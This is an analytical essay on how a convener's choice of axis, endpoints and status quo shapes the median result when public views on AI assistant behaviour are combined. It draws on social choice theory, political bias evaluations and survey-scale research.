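# Agenda-setting power in framing AI value disputes as one-dimensional

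## What must be fixed before views on an AI are combined

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions a group will answer and which options it may choose between. Political scientists have studied it in city governments and legislatures since the 1960s. It now also matters to AI developers, because one AI system often serves many people who disagree about how it should behave. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, defines it as a relation in which one actor sets an agenda that another must follow, and so limits the other to behaviour that the first finds acceptable, tolerable or desirable.

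The same power can arise when a developer asks the public for its views. Suppose people disagree about how an assistant should answer risky questions, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix or how much of a medicine is too much. An organiser (the convener) asks each person to mark a point between 0 ("cautious") and 10 ("permissive") and sets the assistant at the median mark. The convener counts every answer equally and alters none, but can still influence the result because they wrote the question.

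The example is close to existing practice. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, places five responses on a spectrum: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance (general information that nobody could act on) and full compliance. Assistants have differed in where they fall on it. When *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models on contested scenarios, OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive and risky requests outright markedly more often than the others. Developers also consult the public about such matters. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave.

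### Why the median is attractive

A shared system's principals are the people or groups whose views it should serve. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. Who counts as a principal is open to dispute. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, includes those who build, regulate or use a system as well as those who merely live with its effects, and argues that a system can be well aligned with one group while it is badly aligned with another.

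Suppose five principals have favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each principal likes options less the further they lie from her favourite point in either direction. The principal at 4 then prefers 5 to 6, and 3 to 2. Single-peakedness doesn't determine how she ranks 3 against 6, because they lie on opposite sides of her favourite point.

Duncan Black (1948) proved in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* that if a committee has an odd number of members, and the motions can be ordered so that every member's preferences are single-peaked, the median member's favourite defeats every other motion by a simple majority. In the example, the median principal is the one at 5. That position defeats any higher one with the votes of the principals at 2, 4 and 5, and any lower one with the votes of those at 5, 7 and 9. The proof uses only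 the order of the peaks, so the principal at 9 could move to 6 without changing the result.

Black thought it reasonable to assume that members vote according to their real valuations, and Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black*, a lecture on the article, that manipulation was not yet an issue for him. Unlike the average, the median resists manipulation anyway. The five marks average 5.4. If the principal at 9 writes 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which suits her better. The principal at 2 can lower it to 5 by writing 0. Neither exaggeration changes the median, which stays at 5. The principal at 9 can shift the median only by writing a mark below 5, which moves it away from her, to 4 if she writes 4 or less. Similarly, the principal at 2 can only raise it. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting a preference, whatever the others report.

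AI developers have reason to want this property. Many assistants learn from people's comparisons of answers, which training turns into a score that the model learns to raise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats these people as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgements, and cites a formal result that they can have an incentive to misreport. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) says that conventional methods of learning from preferences are not strictly strategyproof, and its own method achieves only a weaker, bounded guarantee. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) surveys remedies, including a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes a median of statistical estimates and is approximately strategyproof.

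By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that must accept any ranking and can produce three or more outcomes is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins. A single scale avoids this result because it admits only single-peaked rankings (16 of the 120 possible rankings of five responses), and choosing the median favourite is strategyproof when rankings are limited in this way. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a related result for rules that output a whole ranking instead of one winner. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no such rule can be strategyproof if it treats voters alike and respects any preference they all share.

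So the protection against strategic answers depends on restricting what people may prefer, and real people's preferences may not fit the restriction. For example, a principal who cares above all about candour might prefer a full answer, then a refusal with reasons, and last a vague half-answer, which in the words of *Let Them Down Easy!* creates "an illusion of compliance". Her preferences have two peaks on the five-step spectrum, so she can't convey them with a single mark.

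Even where every preference is single-peaked, strategyproofness does not single out the plain median. Hervé Moulin settled in 1980 which rules qualify, in a theorem that *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates. He asked for three properties: the rule is strategyproof, it treats participants alike, and it never picks an option when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. The rules with all three are exactly those of the form

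outcome = median(p₁, …, pₙ, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the p's are the principals' peaks and the x's are fixed numbers, or "phantom voters", that whoever designs the rule picks in advance. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the version for outcomes on an interval with fixed ends, which is the convener's situation. Five principals call for four phantoms. Two at 0 and two at 10 cancel out and leave the plain median, 5. All four at 0 yield 2, the most cautious mark; all four at 10 yield 9; all four at 6 yield 6, which was nobody's favourite. A convener who could guess the peaks could therefore obtain any result from 2 to 9 with a rule that gives everyone a reason to answer honestly.

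### The three choices that come first

Suppose the convener commits to the plain median. Three things remain to fix before the first answer comes in.

The axis is the single dimension on which principals place themselves. An axis running from "cautious" to "permissive" combines three aims that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, lists separately: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. A principal who wants frank answers with strong warnings is asking for more of both the first and second aims, so it is unclear where she should place herself.

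The endpoints are the most extreme positions on the scale and their labels. "Permissive" could stop at general safety information or extend to detailed instructions, and a mark at 7 would mean something different in each case. The position of the dividing line is also a choice. In its user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* counted only full compliance as compliance and treated the other four responses, including the partial answer, as variations of refusal. In a follow-up to its survey, OpenAI had people rate criteria for a response from −10 to 10, where a positive score meant "do this" and a negative score meant "avoid this".

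The status quo is the behaviour that stands if the principals adopt no proposal. It might be the assistant's present behaviour, an earlier version's behaviour, or refusal of every risky question. It matters when someone puts a proposal to the principals to accept or reject, because a majority may accept a proposal it dislikes if the status quo is worse. It has no effect if the convener has promised to implement the median, whatever it is.

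Black deliberately left all this out of his theorem. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", he wrote, and he took the motions as given. That is a fair way to isolate a result about voting. The literature on agenda power addresses where the motions come from.

### Three ideas of agenda power

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider published *The Semi-Sovereign People* in 1960. An Oxford handbook chapter on the book, *E. E. Schattschneider*, credits him with developing the idea of agenda-setting as the "conflict of conflicts". A society has more possible conflicts than it can conduct at once, so a prior struggle decides which of them will divide people. Schattschneider regarded the power to define the alternatives as the supreme power. He also held that every change in the scope of a conflict has a bias. Miller (2007), in *The Representational Biases of Federalism*,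 is more cautious and treats which venues are open to which interests as an empirical question. In the convener's exercise, a conflict between caution and permissiveness has displaced other possible conflicts, such as one between users and the developer over who should bear the legal risk of a bad answer.

*Two Faces of Power*, by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), responded to Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl had followed decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people were influential in each, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Bachrach and Baratz replied that he had looked at only one face of power. The second is exercised when somebody sustains values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from reaching a decision at all. When this works best, researchers have no decision to observe,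 and those who dominate may not know that they do. In the same way, a principal who objects to the developer storing people's risky questions has a definite grievance that the scale gives her no way to express.

Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Power can also shape what people want, so that no grievance forms. Someone who has only heard assistants described as too cautious or too permissive may come to think of her own opinion as a point on a line between the two.

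One way to tell the three ideas apart is to imagine interviewing the five principals afterwards. If Schattschneider's idea fits the case, they describe a real disagreement, though a different one could have divided them instead. If Bachrach and Baratz's idea fits, at least one of them reports a complaint that the exercise did not allow for. Under Lukes's third dimension, they may all be content, which is why this kind of power is so hard to demonstrate.

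Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate issues that somebody had covertly suppressed from issues that a general bias had kept down, and that their approach did little to help empirical research. Baldwin thinks the debate was more about method than about the concept of power. Dahl had defined power as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and Baldwin reads this definition as already covering control of the agenda.

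Debnam's complaint has less force against a public-input exercise than against city politics, because a nondecision in New Haven left little trace, while a convener's scale is written down and has an identifiable author. More important here, Lukes conceded in 2005 that he had been mistaken in 1974 to hold that power over people is always against their interests, and he gave seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. So a convener may have agenda power and use it well, and pointing out that power does not mean accusing anyone of abusing it.

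### The argument and its weak points

From these materials one can build an argument against treating the median mark as a neutral summary of what people think:

1. Combining views on one scale requires someone to fix the axis, the endpoints and the status quo.
2. Different defensible choices of these give different results from the same sincere views.
3. The participants' views do not by themselves dictate the choice.
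4. So whoever chooses has power over the outcome, and those affected may ask for the choice to be justified and open to challenge.

The part of the first premise about the axis is nearly true by definition, because a median needs ordered options. The premise's weak point is the word "someone", because people could answer in their own words and a statistical method could then extract the axis from their answers.

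The second premise could be true, but it needs examples and data. A principal may be at 2 on how much detail an assistant should give and at 9 on how fully it should explain a refusal, so the median principal on one axis need not be the median principal on the other. Experiments on issue framing also show that a change of wording can change which considerations people weigh. A sceptic will accept that this can happen but doubt that it matters much, arguing that sensible framings of a real dispute usually lead to similar outcomes.

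*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) supports the third premise, though it addresses a related problem. It examines AI systems that recommend one option to a group, and finds that reasonable ways of combining the same ratings can disagree, so the ratings alone do not determine a joint choice. That point concerns the rule for combining ratings, but it applies at least as strongly to the axis, which the convener chooses before there are any ratings to combine. People's unprompted wishes also do not fall along one line. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) asked for openness about sources, a different manner in professional and casual settings, freedom from discrimination, and a range of viewpoints. About 18 per cent wanted critical thinking and reflexivity, and 1 per cent explicitly rejected personalisation. One could draw several axes from this list,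 which does not rank them. An obvious reply is that the participants could vote on the axis first.

The fourth premise moves the argument from a fact about procedures to a claim about what people are owed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports this claim. It says that equal weighting, consensus and other methods of aggregation "encode different normative priorities", and that in high-stakes settings the choice among them may need participatory or institutional justification. LaCroix goes further and says that alignment requires ways for affected communities to contest decisions. OpenAI itself has written that "no single person or institution should define" how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, which is hard to square with letting one company define the scale. One objection is that somebody has to choose, and that a convener who cannot foresee whom the choice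 will favour has influenced the outcome without holding power over anyone.

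## Choosing the axis

The principal who wants frank answers with strong warnings would report a different position to the convener if the scale changed. Two attributes and three principals are enough to show how much the choice of scale can change the result.

Let x be the amount of detail an assistant gives on risky questions and y the amount of warning or comment it adds, each from 0 to 10. A package is a pair such as (5, 2), which means moderate detail and few warnings. Each principal has an ideal point, the package she likes best, and she prefers whichever of two packages is nearer to it. A wants little detail and many warnings, so her ideal point is (2, 8). B wants moderate detail and dislikes lectures, so hers is (5, 1). C wants nearly full detail with a fair amount of warning, so hers is (9, 6).

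An axis is a straight line of packages through this square. Each principal's peak is the point on the line closest to her ideal point (Nicholas Miller, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, 2014). Her preferences along the line are single-peaked, so Black's theorem applies to any such line, and nobody gains by misreporting. The table gives the principals' peaks on three axes, as fractions of the way along each.

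| Axis | A | B | C | Median principal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Caution to freedom", from (0, 10) to (10, 0) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | C | (6.5, 3.5) |
| "Minimal to engaged", from (0, 0) to (10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | A | (5, 5) |
| Detail only, with warnings fixed at 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B | (5, 2) |

A convener could defend any of these three axes. "Caution to freedom" treats detail and warnings as rivals, as many people do when they talk about the subject. "Minimal to engaged" contrasts a terse assistant with a thorough one. Asking about detail alone would suit a developer whose lawyers had already settled the warnings. Each principal is the median on one axis, where she decides the outcome and does best, although nobody lied or changed her mind between axes. A, for example, ends up 4.2 from her ideal point under "minimal to engaged" and more than 6 from it under either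 of the others.

### Why no package wins outright

No package in the square defeats every other. If one did, we could judge an axis by whether it led to that package. The next table gives the distance of three packages from each principal's ideal point, and each principal votes for the nearer of any two.

| Package | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6.5, 3.5) | 6.36 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| (5.6, 6.5) | 3.90 | 5.53 | 3.44 |
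| (3.8, 5) | 3.50 | 4.18 | 5.30 |

A and C outvote B to move the group from (6.5, 3.5) to (5.6, 6.5). A and B then outvote C to move it to (3.8, 5). Finally, B and C outvote A to move it back to (6.5, 3.5), where it began.

A theorem that Charles Plott published in 1967 rules out a fourth package that defeats every other, which the cycle alone does not. Miller's restatement assumes an odd number of voters with distinct ideal points on a plane, each of whom prefers the nearer of two options. A package then defeats every other by simple majority if and only if it is one voter's ideal point and the remaining voters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through the package, on opposite sides of it. With three principals, one ideal point must lie on the straight line between the other two. If C moved to (3.5, 4.5), halfway between A and B, her favourite would win.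 The smallest step off that line would leave the group without a winner again, so in two dimensions a winner is extremely unlikely.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when there is no winner and voters prefer the nearer option in two or more dimensions, a finite series of majority votes leads from any package to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to voters whose preferences need only be continuous, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The final package can even be one that every voter likes less than the same alternative.

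In the example, this takes three votes, starting from (6.5, 3.5). In the first, A and C prefer (8, 9) to the starting package. In the second, A and B prefer (0, 3) to (8, 9). In the third, B and C prefer (10, 0), which is full detail and no warnings, to (0, 3). All three principals like (10, 0) less than the original package.

McKelvey inferred that someone who knows the voters' preferences and controls the sequence of votes can control the outcome. He did not predict that majorities wander like this by themselves. Miller notes that actual decisions look fairly stable and considers the popular gloss "anything can happen" exaggerated.

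Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what the agenda setter needs:

- The setter must know everyone's preferences.
- Voters must act on very slight preferences, as C does above in choosing between distances of 3.54 and 3.44.
- They must take each vote as it comes. Had A foreseen the vote on (10, 0), she would have done better to keep (8, 9) than to help (0, 3) defeat it.
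- The status quo must enter the voting first, whereas Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings it in last. In a final vote against (6.5, 3.5), (10, 0) would lose unanimously.
- The setter must be free to make many proposals, as far apart as necessary.

Foresight protects voters less than this list suggests. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. With three or more dimensions and enough rounds before a deadline, the setter almost always obtains their favourite package, or something very close to it, even when voters look ahead. This result does not hold on a single axis. If the status quo lies between the setter's favourite and the median principal's, no proposal can please both the setter and a majority. Reducing a dispute to one dimension therefore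 gives principals some protection from whoever makes proposals along that dimension, but none from whoever chose it.

A convener who asks a single question needs much less than McKelvey's setter, who needs a series of votes, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. But Miller observes that with an odd number of voters, every package is the median peak on at least one line through it. A convener who knew the voters' ideal points and could ask about any line could therefore obtain any package inside the square with one question, if the voters answered honestly. For example, if the convener fixes warnings at 10 and asks only about detail, B is the median and the result is (5, 10), although A, B and C would all prefer (5, 8).

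In practice, participants accept a scale without comment only if it already has a name. The convener could obtain (8, 9) with a line from roughly (5.3, 10) to (10, 8.25), but no familiar phrase describes that scale, and participants would wonder where it came from.

### Asking one question at a time

Kenneth Shepsle responded to the instability results in 1979 by looking at how legislatures organise their work. They divide business among committees by jurisdiction, and rules limit which amendments the parent body can make. He showed that such arrangements, together with members' preferences, can produce a stable outcome where unrestricted majority voting would not. He called this outcome a structure-induced equilibrium. Voting on one dimension at a time is a standard example. The group ends at the median on each dimension, and no proposal that changes only one dimension can defeat that point.

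A convener could copy this by asking about detail and warnings separately. The median answers are 5 for detail and 6 for warnings, so the result is (5, 6). As on a single scale, no one can gain by answering either question dishonestly.

However, a majority may still prefer another option to the stable outcome. A and B both prefer (4, 5.5) to (5, 6), but it never comes to a vote because it changes detail and warnings together. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, remark that under such a procedure probably nobody will notice that a majority would have preferred something else. They still recommend the procedure, partly because it selects the outright winner whenever there is one. It works less well for a principal who wants strong warnings only if the assistant gives dangerous detail. She can't say how much warning she wants until she knows how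 much detail the others have chosen, so if the convener asks both questions at once, she has to guess.

The result also depends on which pair of questions the convener picks. "Caution to freedom" and "minimal to engaged" are the original two attributes rotated by 45 degrees, and they describe the same packages. Their medians, 0.65 and 0.5, meet at (6.5, 3.5) instead of (5, 6). Feld and Grofman give the example of a university department that is hiring. It could decide first on seniority and then on theoretical or empirical orientation, or first on ideology and then on whether it wants someone who asks big questions. They suspect that some of the apparently irrational haggling over procedure at faculty meetings happens because people tacitly understand that this choice matters. Statistics alone cannot identify the right pair, since any rotation of two dimensions accounts equally well for the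 differences among people's preferences.

Feld and Grofman's main theorem, though, partly supports the view that sensible framings lead to similar results. A median line has no more than half the ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Whichever pair of perpendicular axes the convener chooses, the result lies within √2 times the yolk's radius of the yolk's centre (√m times in m dimensions). For A, B and C, the centre is near (5.5, 4.9) and the radius is about 2.0, so the result can be no further than 2.9 from the centre, which still leaves a good part of the square. But the choice of axes matters most in small groups, and under reasonable symmetry conditions the yolk shrinks as the number of voters grows. Feld and Grofman conclude that the differences are usually small and "might be better tolerated than fought".

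This limit applies only when the convener asks about every dimension. A convener who asks about one line and fixes everything else can get a result well outside it, such as (5, 10), which lies 5.1 from the centre. Adding participants doesn't prevent this. If a million principals were spread evenly around (5, 5), fixing warnings at 2 would still yield (5, 2). So in a large consultation, what the convener leaves off the scale can matter as much as it did with three people, even though the choice between two complete sets of axes may hardly matter.

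People who lose under one set of dimensions have a reason to propose another. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, list changing the dimensions of choice among the ordinary ways losers upset a settled outcome, along with inventing new options and moving the decision elsewhere. Changing the dimensions is one form of what William Riker called heresthetic. Shepsle's stability therefore lasts only as long as the structure that produces it. Feld and Grofman point out that when the group itself chooses the dimensions, the old indeterminacy can return.

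### Political bias as an axis

A government and two developers all want to limit political bias in language models, and each has had to decide what to look for. None of them took the median of a public vote, so their decisions are evidence about how institutions come to choose different scales, but only indirect evidence about how much the scale changes a collective result.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, directs US agencies to buy only language models built in line with two principles. One is truth-seeking, which covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke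 AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an AI policy database entry, adds that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs.

This neutrality scale has a label at only one end. The general wording would also cover a dogma of the right, but the only named example comes from the left, so a procurement officer has a much clearer idea of what to look for on that side. Because the prohibition includes the word "intentionally", it also seems to exclude a slant that a model absorbs from its training data without anyone having wanted it. Even the labelled end isn't very clear. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to favour discrimination.

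OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) starts from the two-sided aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". According to The Decoder, the company wrote around 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded from liberal-leaning through neutral to conservative-leaning. An automated grader then looked for five faults, which Particle News' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* lists as invalidating the user, escalating the user's rhetoric, expressing personal political views, covering the sides asymmetrically, and refusing without good reason.

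OpenAI's five axes describe different ways bias can appear, while the politics of its prompts vary along a single axis, from liberal to conservative. Varying the prompts this way showed that strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly conservative ones from GPT-5 and the older models, a difference that a test ignoring political direction would have missed. The liberal-conservative axis is less useful for representing a user who wants both low taxes and open borders, or one who mainly objects to large technology companies and thinks both parties are too friendly to them. It also works poorly in other countries, since in much of Europe a "liberal" is someone who favours free markets.

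Anthropic has published political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. The method it described in November 2025, called Paired Prompts, gives a model requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether it responds differently. The scale runs from equal to unequal treatment, which is convenient because nobody has to decide what the neutral answer to a political question would be. But because each pair covers only two perspectives, the comparison by itself can't detect neglect of a third position, or an assumption that both sides share and an outsider would dispute.

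The differences between these yardsticks matter when the facts favour one side. Suppose a false claim is popular with supporters of one party and an assistant corrects it. The order's truth-seeking principle supports the correction. A paired comparison would probably show that the assistant challenged one user and agreed with the other, and a grader checking for asymmetric coverage might also mark it down. An assistant that let the claim pass could look more even-handed. Which assistant is less biased depends on whether bias means distance from the truth or from the midpoint between the parties, and a single axis can measure both only if the truth always lies at that midpoint.

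If a convener asked the public to place the ideal assistant between "left" and "right", people would mark the middle for different reasons. Some would want an assistant that stays out of politics, some would want one that argues both sides at full strength, and some would want to hear their own centrist opinions. A median of 5 would accurately summarize these marks, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it about what to build. OpenAI's list of faults is more useful than its political axis because it separates unwarranted refusals from personal opinions. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the company regards political bias as an open research problem and that the industry has no agreed definition of it.

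### Values without a common scale

All this assumes that a better axis, or a larger set of axes, could represent what people care about. Spizzirri (2026) denies this in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy, honesty and other basic values have no common measure, so no one can rank them on a single scale. On this view, there are no correct weights to find. Spizzirri's example is a moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, where any fixed weighting sacrifices something important in some cases.

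Most technical work on alignment proceeds as if Berlin were wrong. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 90 per cent treated values as measurable, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample leans that way because the researchers drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. Their annotators agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 54 per cent of the time on whether it assumed one basic value or several, so the figure on measurability is more reliable than any on the number of basic values.

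Berlin's view causes trouble for the median only if "no common measure" means that a person cannot rank some packages at all, since she may then have no single preferred position to mark on the axis. If the phrase means only that candour and care have no common unit, the median survives. Black's theorem requires only her ranking, and she can prefer one package to another without a unit for adding up the two values.

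C's peak on the axis from caution to freedom is 0.65 only because she counts a step of detail and a step of warning as equal. If she looked at detail alone she would mark 0.9, and if she looked at warnings alone, 0.4. B's mark could fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the weights. A's mark stays the same under any weighting because her ideal point lies on the line. If C believes that candour and care can't be traded against each other, no single mark between 0.4 and 0.9 is her true one. A strategyproof rule is then little use to her, since she has no preference to misreport. Asking about detail and warnings separately would spare her the trade, but the two medians would still combine into one package, and the group would have traded one value for the other without anyone having judged the exchange worthwhile.

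One reply is that the assistant has to act anyway. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, its answer will contain some amount of detail and some amount of warning, whatever the truth about values. Spizzirri accepts this and uses it against researchers who hope to avoid weighting values by keeping a set of options, none of which is better than another in every respect. When the system acts, it must pick one of them, whether by an implicit weighting, by an arbitrary choice, or by referring each decision to a human, which is impractical for a system that answers millions of people.

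The need to act is a good reason to have some rule, and the median may be as good as any, but the median mark still doesn't measure what the principals value. A convener who takes Berlin seriously can't defend an axis by claiming that it contains the right trade-off between candour and care. The convener needs another defence, such as that the axis includes everyone's main concern. The convener can also reduce the number of decisions that everyone must share. OpenAI describes its commitment as keeping ChatGPT objective by default "with the user in control". Under such an arrangement, the principals have to settle only the default and the limits within which each user may depart from it.

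## Choosing the endpoints

Even if everyone accepts that "cautious to permissive" is the right axis, the convener still has to decide where it starts and ends. The convener controls the range of behaviours open to principals, the labels that define the ends, and the spacing of the positions between them. This section reuses the first example, in which five principals have favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, with a median of 5 and an average of 5.4.

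### Cutting the range

Suppose the developer's lawyers rule out everything above 6. The convener offers a scale from 0 to 6, with each number standing for the same behaviour as before. The principals at 7 and 9 write 6, the closest number available, so the marks become 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The average falls to 4.6, but the median is still 5. If the convener instead offers only 6 to 10, the three most cautious principals all write 6, and the median rises to 6.

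In general, cutting the range changes the median only if the cut excludes it. Marks beyond the new ends move to the nearest end, but the cut doesn't reverse the order of any two principals, so the same principal stays in the middle. She gets her favourite point if the range includes it, and the nearest end if it doesn't.

This suggests that choosing the endpoints gives the convener little power. A convener who dislikes 5 can't get rid of it by trimming the extremes. They have to exclude 5 itself, and then a majority of the marks pile up at one end, where anyone who sees the data will notice them. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that under every strategyproof rule on a single scale, any mark below the result could move to the bottom of the scale, and any mark above it to the top, without changing the result.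 The five principals could have written 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the result would still be 5. Since it makes no difference how far a principal's mark is from the result, a convener gains nothing by limiting that distance.

Under an average, the range matters a great deal, and a convener may have good reasons to restrict it. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, compares the average with the median for a group whose members hold different private information. When that information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the permitted reports optimally, the average yields higher total welfare for the group. One advantage of a narrower range is that it limits how far anyone can move the average by exaggerating.

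Even a cut that doesn't change the median erases the record that one principal wanted 9. An "other" box would probably not recover this. In *Response Alternatives*, a review of research on survey answers, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) note that people seldom report an opinion missing from the listed options, even when the list ends with "other".

### Answering by position

The rule about cuts assumes that a principal treats 5 as the name of a particular behaviour and writes 5 whichever other numbers the scale includes. She might instead place herself about halfway along whatever scale she is given. If all five principals keep their relative places, their marks on the scale from 0 to 6 become 1.2, 2.4, 3, 4.2 and 5.4, and the median is 3. On the scale from 6 to 10, the median would be 8. The convener could then move the result a long way without excluding anybody's favourite, and the marks would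 look ordinary.

There is good evidence that people do some of this. In *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and three colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list of short viewing times and others from a list of long ones.

| Short list | Share | Long list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
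| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Only 16.2 per cent of those with the short list reported more than two and a half hours, against 37.5 per cent of those with the long list. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), with 5,899 people in 36 samples from several countries. They measured an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, almost exactly the original 0.50. It was statistically significant in two thirds of the samples and never significantly reversed. The effect did not depend on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or inside or outside the United States.

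The same table also supports the median's defenders. If people had answered purely by position, the two groups would have filled the six rows in the same proportions, and about 93 per cent of those with the long list would have reported more than two and a half hours. The actual figure was 37.5 per cent, a little over a quarter of the way from 16.2 to 93. In both groups the median respondent reported watching for less than two and a half hours. If the median principal moved by the same fraction on the scale from 0 to 6, she would write about 4.4, between the 5 of the general rule and the 3 of purely relative answering.

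How much television someone watches is a matter of fact, though, while a principal's mark expresses a preference. Schwarz and Hippler attribute the effect to memory. People don't remember each evening of television separately, so they estimate, and they assume that the middle of the list represents typical viewing. The effect is larger when people report on somebody else's habits and disappears when they can first look through a programme guide. A principal isn't recalling anything, but she may be just as unsure of her answer if she has never considered how much an assistant should tell a stranger about mixing bleach and ammonia. A set of sample answers, one for each point on the scale, would be her equivalent of the programme guide.

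### The pull of the middle

Experiments on consumer choice come closer to the convener's problem, because participants say what they want. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain support when it became the middle one, because he expected people who were unsure how to weigh two attributes to look for a choice they could justify. He tested this on 372 students and found that, across eleven comparisons, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Nine of the differences were statistically significant.

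His calculator experiment is a good test of the median. The calculators ranged from 8 functions to 40, and those with more functions had a higher risk of repair. One group of students chose among calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, another among 16, 24 and 32, and a third among 24, 32 and 40. All three groups could choose 24, but the median choice was 16 in the first group, 24 in the second and 32 in the third, the middle option each time.

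Fixed, single-peaked preferences would not have produced this pattern. In the second group, 74 per cent chose 24 or 32 functions. If their preferences were fixed and single-peaked, those students would all have chosen 24 when offered only 8, 16 or 24. A similar share of the first group, which had only those options, should therefore have chosen 24, but at most 47 per cent did. The questionnaire had told the students that calculators on the market had between 6 and 98 functions, so they knew the options left some out. If a convener only mentions that a scale leaves out some behaviours, people may likewise still be drawn to its middle.

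An extreme option can influence people's choices even when they can't choose it. Simonson asked students to choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent risk. When the list also showed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When it instead showed an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6 per cent risk, 60 per cent chose the 14-hour battery. By analogy, a convener might shift people's marks up the scale by extending it to answers too permissive for the developer ever to allow.

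The effect can be small. One of Simonson's mouthwashes gained only two points by moving to the middle. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pools 142 experimental observations and concludes that people choose middle options significantly more often, but that the effect varies with the researchers' methods by up to three times its average size. Students choosing mouthwash in a marketing class may also have cared less about their choices than people who rely on an assistant for medical information. Simonson's explanation implies that someone with a settled view should be harder to influence.

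Researchers can also measure the pull toward the middle and correct for it. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) had 550 people choose between lotteries from ordered lists, and varied which options were in the middle. In a standard analysis, participants' attitudes to risk appeared to change with the list. The estimates became stable once the researchers added a penalty to the analysis for answers far from the middle. A convener could make a similar correction, but only after giving different participants different scales.

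### What the labels mean

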